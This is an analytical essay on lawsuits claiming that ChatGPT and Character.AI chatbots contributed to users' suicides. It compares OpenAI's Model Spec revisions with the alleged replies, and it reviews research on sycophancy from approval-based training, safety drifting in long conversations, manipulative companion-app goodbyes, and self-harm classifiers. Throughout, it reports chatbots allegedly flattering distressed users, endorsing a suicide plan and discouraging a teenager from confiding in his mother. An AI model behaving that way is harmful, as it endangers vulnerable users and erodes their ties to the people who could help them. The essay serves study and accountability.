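| August 2026 | No announced change | Clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises | No announced change, but clearer guidance on relationships with teenagers | No announced change |

OpenAI still gave considerable weight to autonomy in the October 2025 version, after the first lawsuits. It preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level of authority, where a user's context alone can override them, to "avoid being paternalistic" (OpenAI, 2025), but it did not put its instructions on self-harm at that level.

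OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the later changes. In October 2025 the company added a section on supporting users' ties to other people. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse to help them hide harm and should encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult. These additions address two of the most serious allegations in *Raine*, that ChatGPT advised Adam on how to hide an injury and later not to open up to his mother.

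No rule in the February version dealt specifically with a chatbot coming between a user and his family. But that version already required ChatGPT to tell a suicidal user that other people cared and could help, which is hard to reconcile with advising him to keep quiet. OpenAI also described the October changes as making "some of our longstanding goals more explicit". If respecting family ties was already a goal in March 2025, the company can't blame the alleged replies on never having thought about it.

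### The claim that OpenAI loosened its rules

On 22 October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide twice before Adam died. According to TIME (2025), the family's lawyers said this changed their case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The family will have to prove that OpenAI knew about the risks and disregarded them.

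Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that, from July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required the chatbot to refuse requests for certain kinds of content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". These included content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The Raines say that OpenAI abandoned this refusal on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, and instructed the model to stay in the conversation instead. They say OpenAI weakened the rules again on 12 February 2025 by leaving self-harm off a list of disallowed content and putting it in a section about taking "extra care".

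OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics but said that it continuously refines its systems to improve safety, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

The documents support part of the Raines' claim. OpenAI did add an instruction to stay in the conversation, and nothing like it appears in the 2022 passage they quote. But Edelson PC read that passage as forbidding any discussion of suicide, which is broader than its wording. The passage would cover a request for a story that depicts self-harm, but not a message from someone who says he is thinking of ending his life, because he isn't asking for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. Unless another passage covered people who wanted to talk about such thoughts, the instruction OpenAI added in May 2024 may have filled a gap.

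The allegation about February 2025 is weaker. The May 2024 version had no list of disallowed content from which OpenAI could remove self-harm. The February version banned encouraging or enabling self-harm with the same level of authority as it banned infringing copyright, which undercuts the Raines' argument that OpenAI treated song lyrics more strictly than suicide. Their lawyers acknowledge the ban but allege that OpenAI knew it was ineffective. The Raines also quote OpenAI's aim of maximising users' autonomy but omit the words before it, "to the extent it is safe and feasible".

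They also point to timing. According to the amended complaint, Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. But publishing a document doesn't in itself change a chatbot, and OpenAI wrote in the February version that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Its release notes list updates to GPT-4o on 29 January and 27 March 2025, but none on 12 February. Adam's worsening distress or his growing attachment to ChatGPT could also explain the increase.

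The May 2024 version is weak evidence for a similar reason. OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though it had based parts of the document on guidance already used in training. The published text therefore probably didn't shape the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI launched five days later. Older guidance with the same content might have shaped it, but then OpenAI would have changed its rules earlier than the Raines allege.

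The Raines object that OpenAI has never restored the refusal. They cite an open letter from September 2025 in which a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts that it isn't human and can't provide the support they need, and direct them to someone they trust or to 988. That advice is closer to the families' view than to the approach of continuing the conversation, so clinicians evidently disagree about how much a chatbot should try to do. But the letter doesn't support the 2022 refusal either, because "I can't answer that" doesn't direct the person to anyone who can help.

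### Where two rules pulled apart

The Raines also argue that OpenAI's rules contradicted each other by requiring ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with suicide while assuming best intentions and never asking users what they meant. The published rules only partly support this. In May 2024, OpenAI told the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear. In a comment in the February 2025 version, OpenAI did say that the model shouldn't ask questions to decide whether to refuse, but the comment was about an example involving explosives. The assumption of good intentions also didn't apply to requests covered by certain safety limits, including those on self-harm.

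The lawyers also allege that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to ignore accumulated evidence and presume innocence with each new message. But in the February text, OpenAI asked the model to consider the user's history where available and, when in doubt, to treat earlier context as still relevant.

The section on preventing harm, which the amended complaint reproduces, contains a more serious conflict. OpenAI told the model to "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm" but not to be "prescriptive about the solution". Someone who may attempt suicide that night needs prescriptive advice, such as to call a particular person now and not to stay alone. A model following both instructions might gently suggest help and then continue the conversation, as ChatGPT allegedly did when Adam wrote that he intended to act that night. The separate rule on self-harm required the model to urge immediate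 help if danger was imminent, but the model had to judge when it was.

Making a user feel heard can also conflict with getting them to accept help. In the suit over Alice, the 24-year-old Canadian, ChatGPT allegedly gave her a crisis referral and then joined her in criticising crisis lines. The February version told the model to avoid dismissing users' feelings and to help them feel heard, and agreeing with her would have seemed to do that. It also told the model to convey that people and resources could help. The duty to point her towards help ranked higher, so the document settled the conflict. But the ranking is useful only if the model detects that a sympathetic reply is giving the user less reason to seek help.

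OpenAI's rule was that the model should default to inaction when two instructions of the highest rank conflicted. This works well when someone asks for dangerous information, but badly when the model is deciding whether to press a suicidal person to get help, because holding back may leave them in danger.

The February version also barred the model from contacting other people on its own initiative, even to help a user resolve a problem with a peer. ChatGPT would have broken that rule by messaging Adam's parents, although OpenAI could have built a separate system to alert them.

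None of these conflicts required ChatGPT to praise a suicide plan. Edelson PC argue that its replies followed OpenAI's February instructions exactly, by acknowledging the emotion, offering reassurance and continuing the conversation. The alleged replies do fit that outline, but the same instructions also told the model not to normalise harmful behaviour or pretend to know what the user was going through, and the ban on encouraging self-harm took priority over them all. If ChatGPT told Adam that his timing made sense, it broke the written rules, so those rules cannot fully explain the reply.

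### How training on approval rewards agreement

A chatbot doesn't follow a rule merely because its developer has published it. In May 2024, OpenAI planned to use the Model Spec to guide the people who create data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method based on human judgments of a model's replies. In a typical version, it works like this:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
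2. A person chooses the better one.
3. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces replies the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a man complains to a chatbot about his sister and asks whether he should stop speaking to her. The chatbot could tell him he deserves better, or it could ask how she would describe the quarrel. If people choose the agreeable reply six times in ten, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to 1.

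Training can greatly enlarge that small advantage. In the standard mathematical model of this method, if a chatbot starts out giving each reply equally often, its odds of giving the agreeable reply after training are the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to some power. The power is larger when the developer lets training move the chatbot further from its starting behaviour. If the power is ten, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the chatbot gives the agreeable reply about 98 per cent of the time. These invented numbers illustrate how a mild preference among raters can become an almost constant habit that nobody asked for.

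Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined real training data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

The method is particularly weak when users are in distress. A rater usually judges a reply soon after it appears, when its comfort is easier to see than any harm it may cause later. ChatGPT allegedly told Adam that his pain was invisible to the person who should have noticed it. A rater might well have scored that remark highly for warmth, but would have had no way of knowing whether it was fair to his mother or would make him less likely to approach her again.

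### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience is the best evidence that training can make a model break a written rule. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models should help users and "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, which it described as more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Four days later it announced that it had reversed the update because of "overly agreeable responses".

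In May 2025, OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

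The update showed that GPT-4o could become much more agreeable without any matching change in the published rules, and that OpenAI's checks could miss such a shift. But the update came too late to explain Adam's conversations or Michael Lines's alleged exchanges in March.

OpenAI had released updates based on users' preferences before. In August 2024, it released a version of GPT-4o that it had found users "tend to prefer", and admitted that it was still working out how to measure and describe changes in the model's behaviour. If OpenAI couldn't describe how the model's replies had changed, it couldn't be sure that they followed its rules as well as before.

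The Raines allege that OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic on purpose, to win users' trust and keep them talking. But OpenAI withdrew the April update, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted as much flattery as possible. Sam Altman also denied such a motive in October 2025, when he wrote that a future ChatGPT would act like a friend only if users wanted it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing". Whatever OpenAI intended, training on approval could have much the same effect as training for engagement, because people tend to return to a chatbot whose replies they approve of.

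### Experiments on personal advice

Early tests of sycophancy often checked whether a model would change a correct factual answer to suit the user. More recent tests cover personal advice, which is closer to the conversations in the lawsuits.

In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues gave eleven models ordinary requests for advice, along with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did. When the researchers presented moral conflicts from each side in turn, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they weren't in the wrong in 48 per cent of cases. The verdict in those cases depended on who was asking, which is a very clear form of deference to the user's own account.

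Cheng, Lee and colleagues then tested how sycophancy affects people in two experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training a chatbot on these ratings would therefore have rewarded the replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

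That finding is directly relevant to the alleged exchange about Adam's mother, in which ChatGPT accepted his interpretation of her silence. It is only indirect evidence about suicide, because the experiments dealt with everyday conflicts and measured what people intended to do soon afterwards. Researchers could not ethically assign suicidal people to a flattering chatbot.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of training in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). They retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. The researchers hadn't told the models to agree with anyone. If GPT-4o's training had a similar side effect,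 ChatGPT would have been most likely to accept Adam's account when he was most unhappy.

### Chatbots that stay in role

Sewell Setzer's case needs a further explanation because he was talking to a character on Character.AI, not a general assistant. A persona on such an app usually begins with a written description, and the model continues the conversation in that character's voice. Because a good reply is one that fits the role, a model playing a devoted queen will tend to answer a sad message with devotion, even if the person who wrote it needs to hear from someone outside the story. That would explain how the character could allegedly discourage Sewell from suicide at first and still never give him a helpline.

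Users could strengthen the effect by editing the chatbot's replies. Character.AI says that Sewell rewrote some of the character's replies. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text before it, so an edited reply would probably make later ones more like it. A user could therefore change the character's behavior within one conversation, without the company retraining the model. Sewell's edits might account for some of the sexual content, but the company has not claimed that he edited the replies about suicide.

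ChatGPT can also play roles. In February 2025, OpenAI instructed it in writing to go along with role-play without imposing an objective point of view. For example, asking for a realistic pirate would automatically lift the guideline against swearing. But no role could lift the ban on encouraging self-harm.

The allegations in Lines's case show how hard that distinction is to apply. His lawyers say ChatGPT answered him as if it were God while he was seriously ill. Speaking as God could be harmless in a comedy sketch, but Lines allegedly believed he might have a divine calling. The instruction to go along with role-play assumes the user knows it is a game. OpenAI's October 2025 guidance on delusions addresses this problem more directly by telling the model to acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs.

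Character.AI could have solved part of the problem with a rule requiring every character to step out of the story when a user wrote openly about suicide. Because that rule would have conflicted with what the company had built the model to do, enforcing it would have required training or separate software. *Garcia* settled before trial, so no jury examined the model's rules or training.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

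On the evidence so far, OpenAI's written rules best explain why ChatGPT kept talking to Adam, and its training best explains why ChatGPT agreed with him. The rules include an instruction never to quit but none to praise the user, and OpenAI has admitted that its training made a later version of the same model too agreeable. A failure of the safeguards over long conversations, which OpenAI has also acknowledged, may also have contributed. The Raines call that explanation a distraction and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

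An expert could test whether the mental health instructions or training on approval produced the deference by comparing Adam's conversations about distress with his ordinary ones about chemistry or universities. ChatGPT should have been unusually agreeable only in the first kind if the instructions were responsible, but in both if training was. The amended complaint alleges that ChatGPT consistently praised his curiosity from the beginning, which slightly favours training. OpenAI has the full transcripts, so the comparison would not require a new experiment.

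Internal documents could settle more, especially the instructions OpenAI gave to the people who rated conversations about suicide and the rewards it used to train each version of GPT-4o that Adam encountered. Records of why the company told its models not to quit conversations would also help. The Raines allege that OpenAI saw refusals as a threat to engagement, but they quote no internal document. If discovery produced one that supported the allegation, their case for intent would be much stronger. If the records showed instead that clinicians had advised OpenAI not to abandon people in distress, the instruction would look like an attempt at good practice.

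Researchers could also give several models the same written instructions and the same invented conversations, then remove the instruction to stay and repeat the test. Differences between models under identical instructions would suggest an effect of training, while a change in one model's behavior after the instruction was removed would suggest an effect of the rule. A prompt is only a rough substitute for a rule used in training, so a small effect from removing the instruction would not completely rule out the Model Spec as a cause.

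*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. Running these tests on GPT-4o and its successors would show how far each model departs from the same text. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026 without immediately changing developers' access, but the exact version Adam used may survive only if the company kept a copy.

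The existing comparisons are less reliable. OpenAI claimed in August 2025 that GPT-5 had made significant progress over GPT-4o in reducing sycophancy, according to Fortune. The September and October revisions of its Model Spec came later, so they can't explain any improvement. But this was OpenAI's own assessment, published the day the Raines sued.

Lines's later exchange may not be a better comparison, because the safer reply may have come from a different model. In October 2025 he again asked GPT-4o to speak as God, and the chatbot allegedly declined. That month, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant when a user had selected a model without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o. Only OpenAI's records could show which model wrote the reply.

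## Do long conversations weaken safeguards and deepen reliance?

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The families make a different claim, that months of heavy use made people dependent on a chatbot and more unwell.

Long conversations could weaken a chatbot's safeguards, deepen a user's reliance on it, or do both. A chatbot could answer well 300 times in a row and still replace a boy's friends, or it could give a new user a dangerous reply in the third message. Most public information about the users' habits comes from the plaintiffs, and no court has made findings on it.

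### How much Adam and Sewell used the chatbots

Edelson PC alleges that by March 2025 Adam Raine was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning, and that 67 per cent of his conversations touched on mental health. The original complaint alleged 650 messages a day, while the amended one alleges 300 chats a day. These figures would roughly match if the second counts only the messages Raine sent.

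No comparable daily figure is known for Sewell Setzer. He used Character.AI for about ten months, from April 2023 until his death in February 2024. His mother alleges in her complaint that he looked for other devices when his parents took away his phone.

These figures don't show how long any single conversation was. Adam could have sent his messages in one very long chat or in many short ones, and OpenAI's warning applies most directly to long chats. The hours and months of use matter more to the claim about dependence.

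### Why a safeguard might weaken

A chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so they influence its later ones. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) suggests that once a model has partly given way, the concession stays in the text and makes another more likely. Suppose a chatbot has spent two hours agreeing with a man that his friends don't deserve him. It may then be less likely to urge him to ring one of them, because that would contradict its earlier replies.

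Salmani and Lewis also blame the way developers train models for safety, which mostly involves short examples and feedback on single replies. Such training may teach a model how to answer a first message about suicide but include few examples of a good reply after hundreds of messages. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long chat the earliest messages may drop out, including the one in which the user first mentioned suicidal thoughts.

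Memory could carry the problem into new chats. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam had called it his "primary lifeline". A model could use that detail to sound more like a close friend, or treat it as a reason for concern. OpenAI said in the same August post that it was working on the second use, so that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately if someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another.

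A dangerous reply also becomes more likely over a long conversation even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply had a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one in 20 replies would be about 18 per cent. Over a day with 650 messages, about 325 of them replies, it would be about 96 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and real errors probably cluster together, but heavy users would still face more danger. Starting a new chat might help if the safeguards weaken with length, but it wouldn't reduce a constant risk of error in each reply.

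### Tests with simulated users

Most researchers use another language model to play the user, to avoid putting real people at risk. For *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 50 imaginary patients and had each one talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. A separate program stopped the conversation as soon as the chatbot did something unsafe, such as guaranteeing that the patient would be fine, acting as their doctor or approving of self-harm.

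The first breach came after an average of 9.21 turns when the patients followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 when they adapted to the chatbot's replies and exploited any weakness. The overall breach rates were similar. Most breaches were promises of certainty or safety. These are much less serious than the replies alleged in the lawsuits, but a frightened person might rely on one instead of seeing a doctor.

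Cheng and colleagues show that a chatbot can pass a test of its first reply and still fail later, but they don't show that the length of the conversation caused the failure. The scripted patients raised harder subjects as they went on, which could also explain the later failures. Even if the risk of a bad reply were small and the same at every turn, many conversations would go several turns before the first one. The earlier failures with adaptive patients suggest that what users say can matter as much as how long they have been talking.

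In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded three models' internal activity while the models answered as themselves and while they played 275 other roles, such as a ghost or a consultant. They used the difference between the two to measure how far a model had moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

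They then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. A model that had drifted was more likely to answer a harmful request, though the correlation was only moderate and some of the characters the models drifted into were harmless.

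Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the scale depends more on the user's latest message than on where it was previously. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. Length could still matter indirectly, because people usually confide more as a conversation goes on. But a long conversation about chemistry homework would probably move the model much less than a short one about grief.

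In one of their examples, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, and eventually wrote of wanting to leave the world behind. Llama replied approvingly. The researchers then repeated the user's messages while preventing the model from drifting. This time it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's words and the number of turns were the same, so the drift probably caused the approving reply. But this was a single conversation with a fairly small model, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in ChatGPT.

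*SimAI* (2026) describes longer conversations between 42 simulated vulnerable users and three commercial models, including GPT-4o. The models' failures resembled those psychologists had found by playing such users themselves, which is some evidence that simulated users can reveal real weaknesses. But the conversations were about psychosis rather than suicide, and the researchers say the results still need checking against conversations with real people.

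Salmani and Lewis found the largest decline. In their test, the share of safe replies fell from 85–100 per cent at the start to 15–44 per cent by the fifty-first reply. Their simulated users were deliberately seeking dangerous medical or weapons information, so those rates are weak evidence of how chatbots respond to people in distress.

### What is known about GPT-4o

For GPT-4o, Edelson PC relies on OpenAI's own safety figures. According to the complaint, the model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 per cent of the time in single-message tests, but only 73.5 per cent of the time in tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may also have contained harder questions, so the gap doesn't show how much of the decline was due to length. If the questions were otherwise alike, the gap would be strong evidence that safe behaviour in one reply didn't carry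 over to a conversation.

OpenAI later claimed a large improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an updated GPT-5 was, by the company's measure, more than 95 per cent reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. The article doesn't define "longer", and a model that is reliable for 30 messages could still fail someone who sends 300. It also matters a great deal whether the failures were clumsy replies or dangerous ones.

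OpenAI has since added tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health (*Update on mental health related work*). In May 2026 it announced changes to help ChatGPT notice danger that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). Both steps suggest that the company still regards long conversations as a problem.

The alleged record of Adam's conversations doesn't show a steady weakening of safeguards. ChatGPT's warning on 27 March 2025 and its advice against opening up to his mother came hours apart, and on 4 April it again suggested medical attention. This pattern better fits a model that reacted strongly to each new message than one whose safeguards weakened a little every day. Conversation length also can't explain why ChatGPT allegedly gave no warning in the first exchanges.

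The suit over Alice, the 24-year-old Canadian, suggests another possible explanation. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT at first directed her to emergency services, and that their conversations deepened after OpenAI updated the model to sound more human (Hamit (2026), in *OpenAI sued by Canadian mother alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide*). If that is right, the replies became worse because of the update, even though the worse replies also came later in her use of ChatGPT. OpenAI says she was using an older version that is no longer available.

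Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by placing the same message about suicidal thoughts at different points in invented conversations and scoring only the reply to it.

| Possible cause | What the test should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Length | The reply is worse after 300 messages about homework than after none |
| Emotional content | The reply is worse after a short talk about grief than after a long one about homework |
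| Saved memories | The reply in a new chat is worse with memory on than with memory off |
| More chances for error | The replies are equally good at every point, but long conversations contain more bad ones |
| A changed model | The reply differs between versions of the model in the same conversation |

More than one row could be true. The situations could be adapted from *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which describes 2,160 scenarios based on reported harms, including suicides. To resemble Adam's alleged use, though, the conversations would need hundreds of messages, far more than the 15 or 20 turns in the tests by Lu and Cheng and their colleagues.

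### Whether long use makes people dependent

Making the model perfectly reliable would address only half of the families' complaint. IT-Online reports that two more plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that several months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. Because both are alive, they can answer questions about their health before they started using ChatGPT and about what changed first.

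Trials offer better evidence about people in general. In the best known, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

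People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less with others and showed more signs of emotional dependence. But participants chose how much to use it, so the lonelier ones may have had more time or more reason to talk. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

Conversation topics were assigned at random, so their effects are easier to interpret. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence. This doesn't fit the simple account that confiding in a chatbot makes people depend on it. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence, perhaps because people came to rely on the chatbot for everyday decisions.

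Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing what the families allege. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), they randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, in trials with 3,532 participants. Over four weeks, people found the relationship-seeking versions less and less appealing but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health.

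Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, the design probably caused the growing attachment. This is the best support so far for the claim that developers can build a chatbot people keep wanting after they have stopped enjoying it. It isn't evidence that the attachment made anyone suicidal, and finding no benefit is not the same as finding harm.

Both trials also match the lawsuits poorly because they lasted only four weeks, whereas Adam used ChatGPT for seven months and Sewell used Character.AI for ten. Adam's alleged 3.7 hours a day is also more than 40 times the minimum daily use that Fang, Liu and colleagues required. If harm begins only with very heavy use, a trial of ordinary users could easily miss it.

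### Do the products try to keep people talking?

Some companion chatbots discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps, including Character.AI and Replika. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty about leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

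That establishes a short-term effect on behaviour, but someone who stays a few more minutes to argue with an app hasn't necessarily become dependent on it. The study also covered products sold as companions, not general assistants such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI denies trying to hold users' attention. Its post *Optimizing ChatGPT* says that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and expresses the hope that satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul". A company can want short visits from people who come back every day, so session length is a poor measure of whether it is encouraging a habit.

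Some evidence counts against OpenAI's account. The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. Adam allegedly began confiding in ChatGPT a few months earlier. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had chosen the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 partly because users in a trial were more likely to return to it daily. If so, engagement influenced at least one decision about the model, though that update came after Adam's death.

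The chats are more ambiguous. Edelson PC treats ChatGPT's repeated offers to listen as proof that it was prolonging the conversation, but a counsellor might make the same offer to someone in distress, and on the clinical view, a chatbot should too. A better test would be what ChatGPT wrote when Adam said he had to sleep or go to school. If it regularly gave him reasons to stay, that would be much stronger evidence for the families than its offers to listen.

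### Heavy use as a sign of distress

People may also talk to a chatbot for hours because they are already unhappy. City AM's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI acknowledges that people who are already struggling may be drawn to the product. In Adam's case, the company points to his earlier suicidal thoughts and says he told ChatGPT that a higher dose of a medicine had worsened his depression (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*).

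The order of events gives this reading some support. Adam described feeling lonely and empty in late autumn 2024, and his use rose most sharply after January 2025, so at least some of his distress came before his heaviest use. A developer that saw only his rising hours might have mistaken a symptom for the cause.

Distress can be both a cause and a result of heavy use. A lonely teenager might talk to a chatbot until three in the morning, sleep badly, avoid his friends the next day and have more reason to talk to the chatbot that night. Sewell's alleged loss of sleep would fit this pattern. If the cycle is real, his earlier unhappiness would explain why he was vulnerable, and the app could still have made him worse.

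OpenAI could look for such a cycle in its own data. If heavy use causes distress, a person's use should often rise before their messages become more hopeless, and their mood should tend to improve after an unrelated interruption, such as a long service outage. If heavy use is only a symptom of distress, the hopeless messages should usually come first, and an interruption should make little difference. Messages are an imperfect guide to mood, because someone can feel worse without writing about it.

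### What the Habib allegations add

Mathias Habib's case is difficult for both sides. According to LBCI, his family says he had no history of mental illness and for nearly three years had used ChatGPT only occasionally, to ask about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he began reading Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it led him from Stoicism to nihilism and harmful ideas about life and death.

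If they are right, a user can be at risk without spending hours a day with a chatbot. The theory that heavy use is a symptom of earlier distress doesn't explain his case well either, since his family reports neither. But families don't always know, and Adam's father says his own family didn't know.

A safeguard might still have weakened over time in this case. Three months of occasional talk about one subject could fill a long chat, or leave saved memories that influenced new chats. Philosophical conversation was also one of the two kinds in which the models Lu and colleagues studied drifted furthest, although those conversations were about AI and his were about how to live. The family's account describes no excessive use, but also says police investigators blamed "prolonged exposure" to philosophical discussions. The full chats, with dates and lengths, would show which description is more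 accurate.

### A trial of session limits

To find out whether long use harms people, researchers would have to randomly assign how long people use a chatbot. They could recruit several thousand adults who already use one heavily, limit half to perhaps 30 minutes a day for six months and leave the rest unrestricted. Every few weeks, they would measure loneliness, sleep, time with other people and symptoms of depression. If the limited group did better, heavy use was probably doing some harm. If both groups fared about the same despite a large difference in use, heavy use would look more like a symptom of existing problems.

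The researchers would need to count the time people spent on every chatbot, because someone who reached the limit on ChatGPT could switch to Claude or Character.AI. They should also compare the groups as assigned, including people who ignored the limit, since those who obey it may have been less attached to begin with. They would have to lift the limit for anyone who was talking about suicide or otherwise in crisis, and have clinicians available to follow up.

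Even this trial could not measure the effect on suicide. At the weekly rate OpenAI estimates, only about six people in a trial of 4,000 would discuss suicide with ChatGPT in a given week, and deaths are far rarer. Researchers would learn more by recruiting only people with recent suicidal thoughts, but that trial would need much closer clinical supervision. Researchers also could not assume that results for adults apply to 14-year-olds. They would need a separate trial with teenagers, with their parents' consent, and it would be safer to ask some of them to use a chatbot less than to ask any of them to use it more.

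## Can a chatbot tell which users are in danger?

A hard stop, a crisis referral and a clinician's follow-up question all depend on noticing that a user may be at risk. Unless a chatbot defers to every user about everything, it needs some way to tell who may be in danger. Developers mostly rely on classifiers, which can miss people in danger and flag people who are safe.

### How a self-harm classifier works

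A self-harm classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labeled according to whether they contain signs of self-harm. It finds which patterns of words go with each label, then scores each new message. The developer chooses a threshold, and any message that scores above it gets a flag. The developer also decides what a flag does, which could range from showing a helpline banner to alerting a person.

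The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. His parents say that none of these flags led OpenAI to end a conversation, alert them or transfer him to a person. No court has tested those claims.

A score of 90 per cent means that the message closely resembled ones people had labelled as self-harm content, not that Adam had a 90 per cent chance of attempting suicide. An essay on the history of suicide might score highly too. But 23 such messages from one 16-year-old, among hundreds of weaker flags, would probably not have been schoolwork. OpenAI would have had 23 chances to notice Adam if it had asked a person to look at an account whenever a message scored above 90 per cent.

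Those scores show that the software could detect one boy's distress, but not how many other users would have crossed the same threshold.

A single message is also weak evidence of whether someone is in danger. Adam's parents allege that he had 300 chats a day with the chatbot. If each was one message, the 20 or so flagged each week were only about 1 per cent of what he wrote. Someone who says he gave his brother his guitar may just have bought a new one, but the same message is more worrying after months of talk about suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations for rising distress but didn't do so to protect him. According to the complaint, the last photograph he sent scored 0 per cent for self-harm, although it showed preparations for his death and followed months of flagged messages.

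The complaint presents the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time. But the Raines filed it before any exchange of evidence, and the passage on the scores doesn't explain how their lawyers obtained them. The lawyers might have run Adam's saved messages through OpenAI's Moderation API, a scoring tool that outside developers can use. In that case the scores would show what OpenAI's software could detect, but not what the company had on file while Adam was alive.

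### Why most flags could be wrong

The Raines also cite OpenAI's claim that the Moderation API can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 per cent accuracy. Accuracy is a misleading measure for something this rare. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85 per cent of them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The number of people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT must be larger, because it includes people with passing thoughts and people worried about a friend, but news reports often treat the two groups as the same. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation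 or intent.

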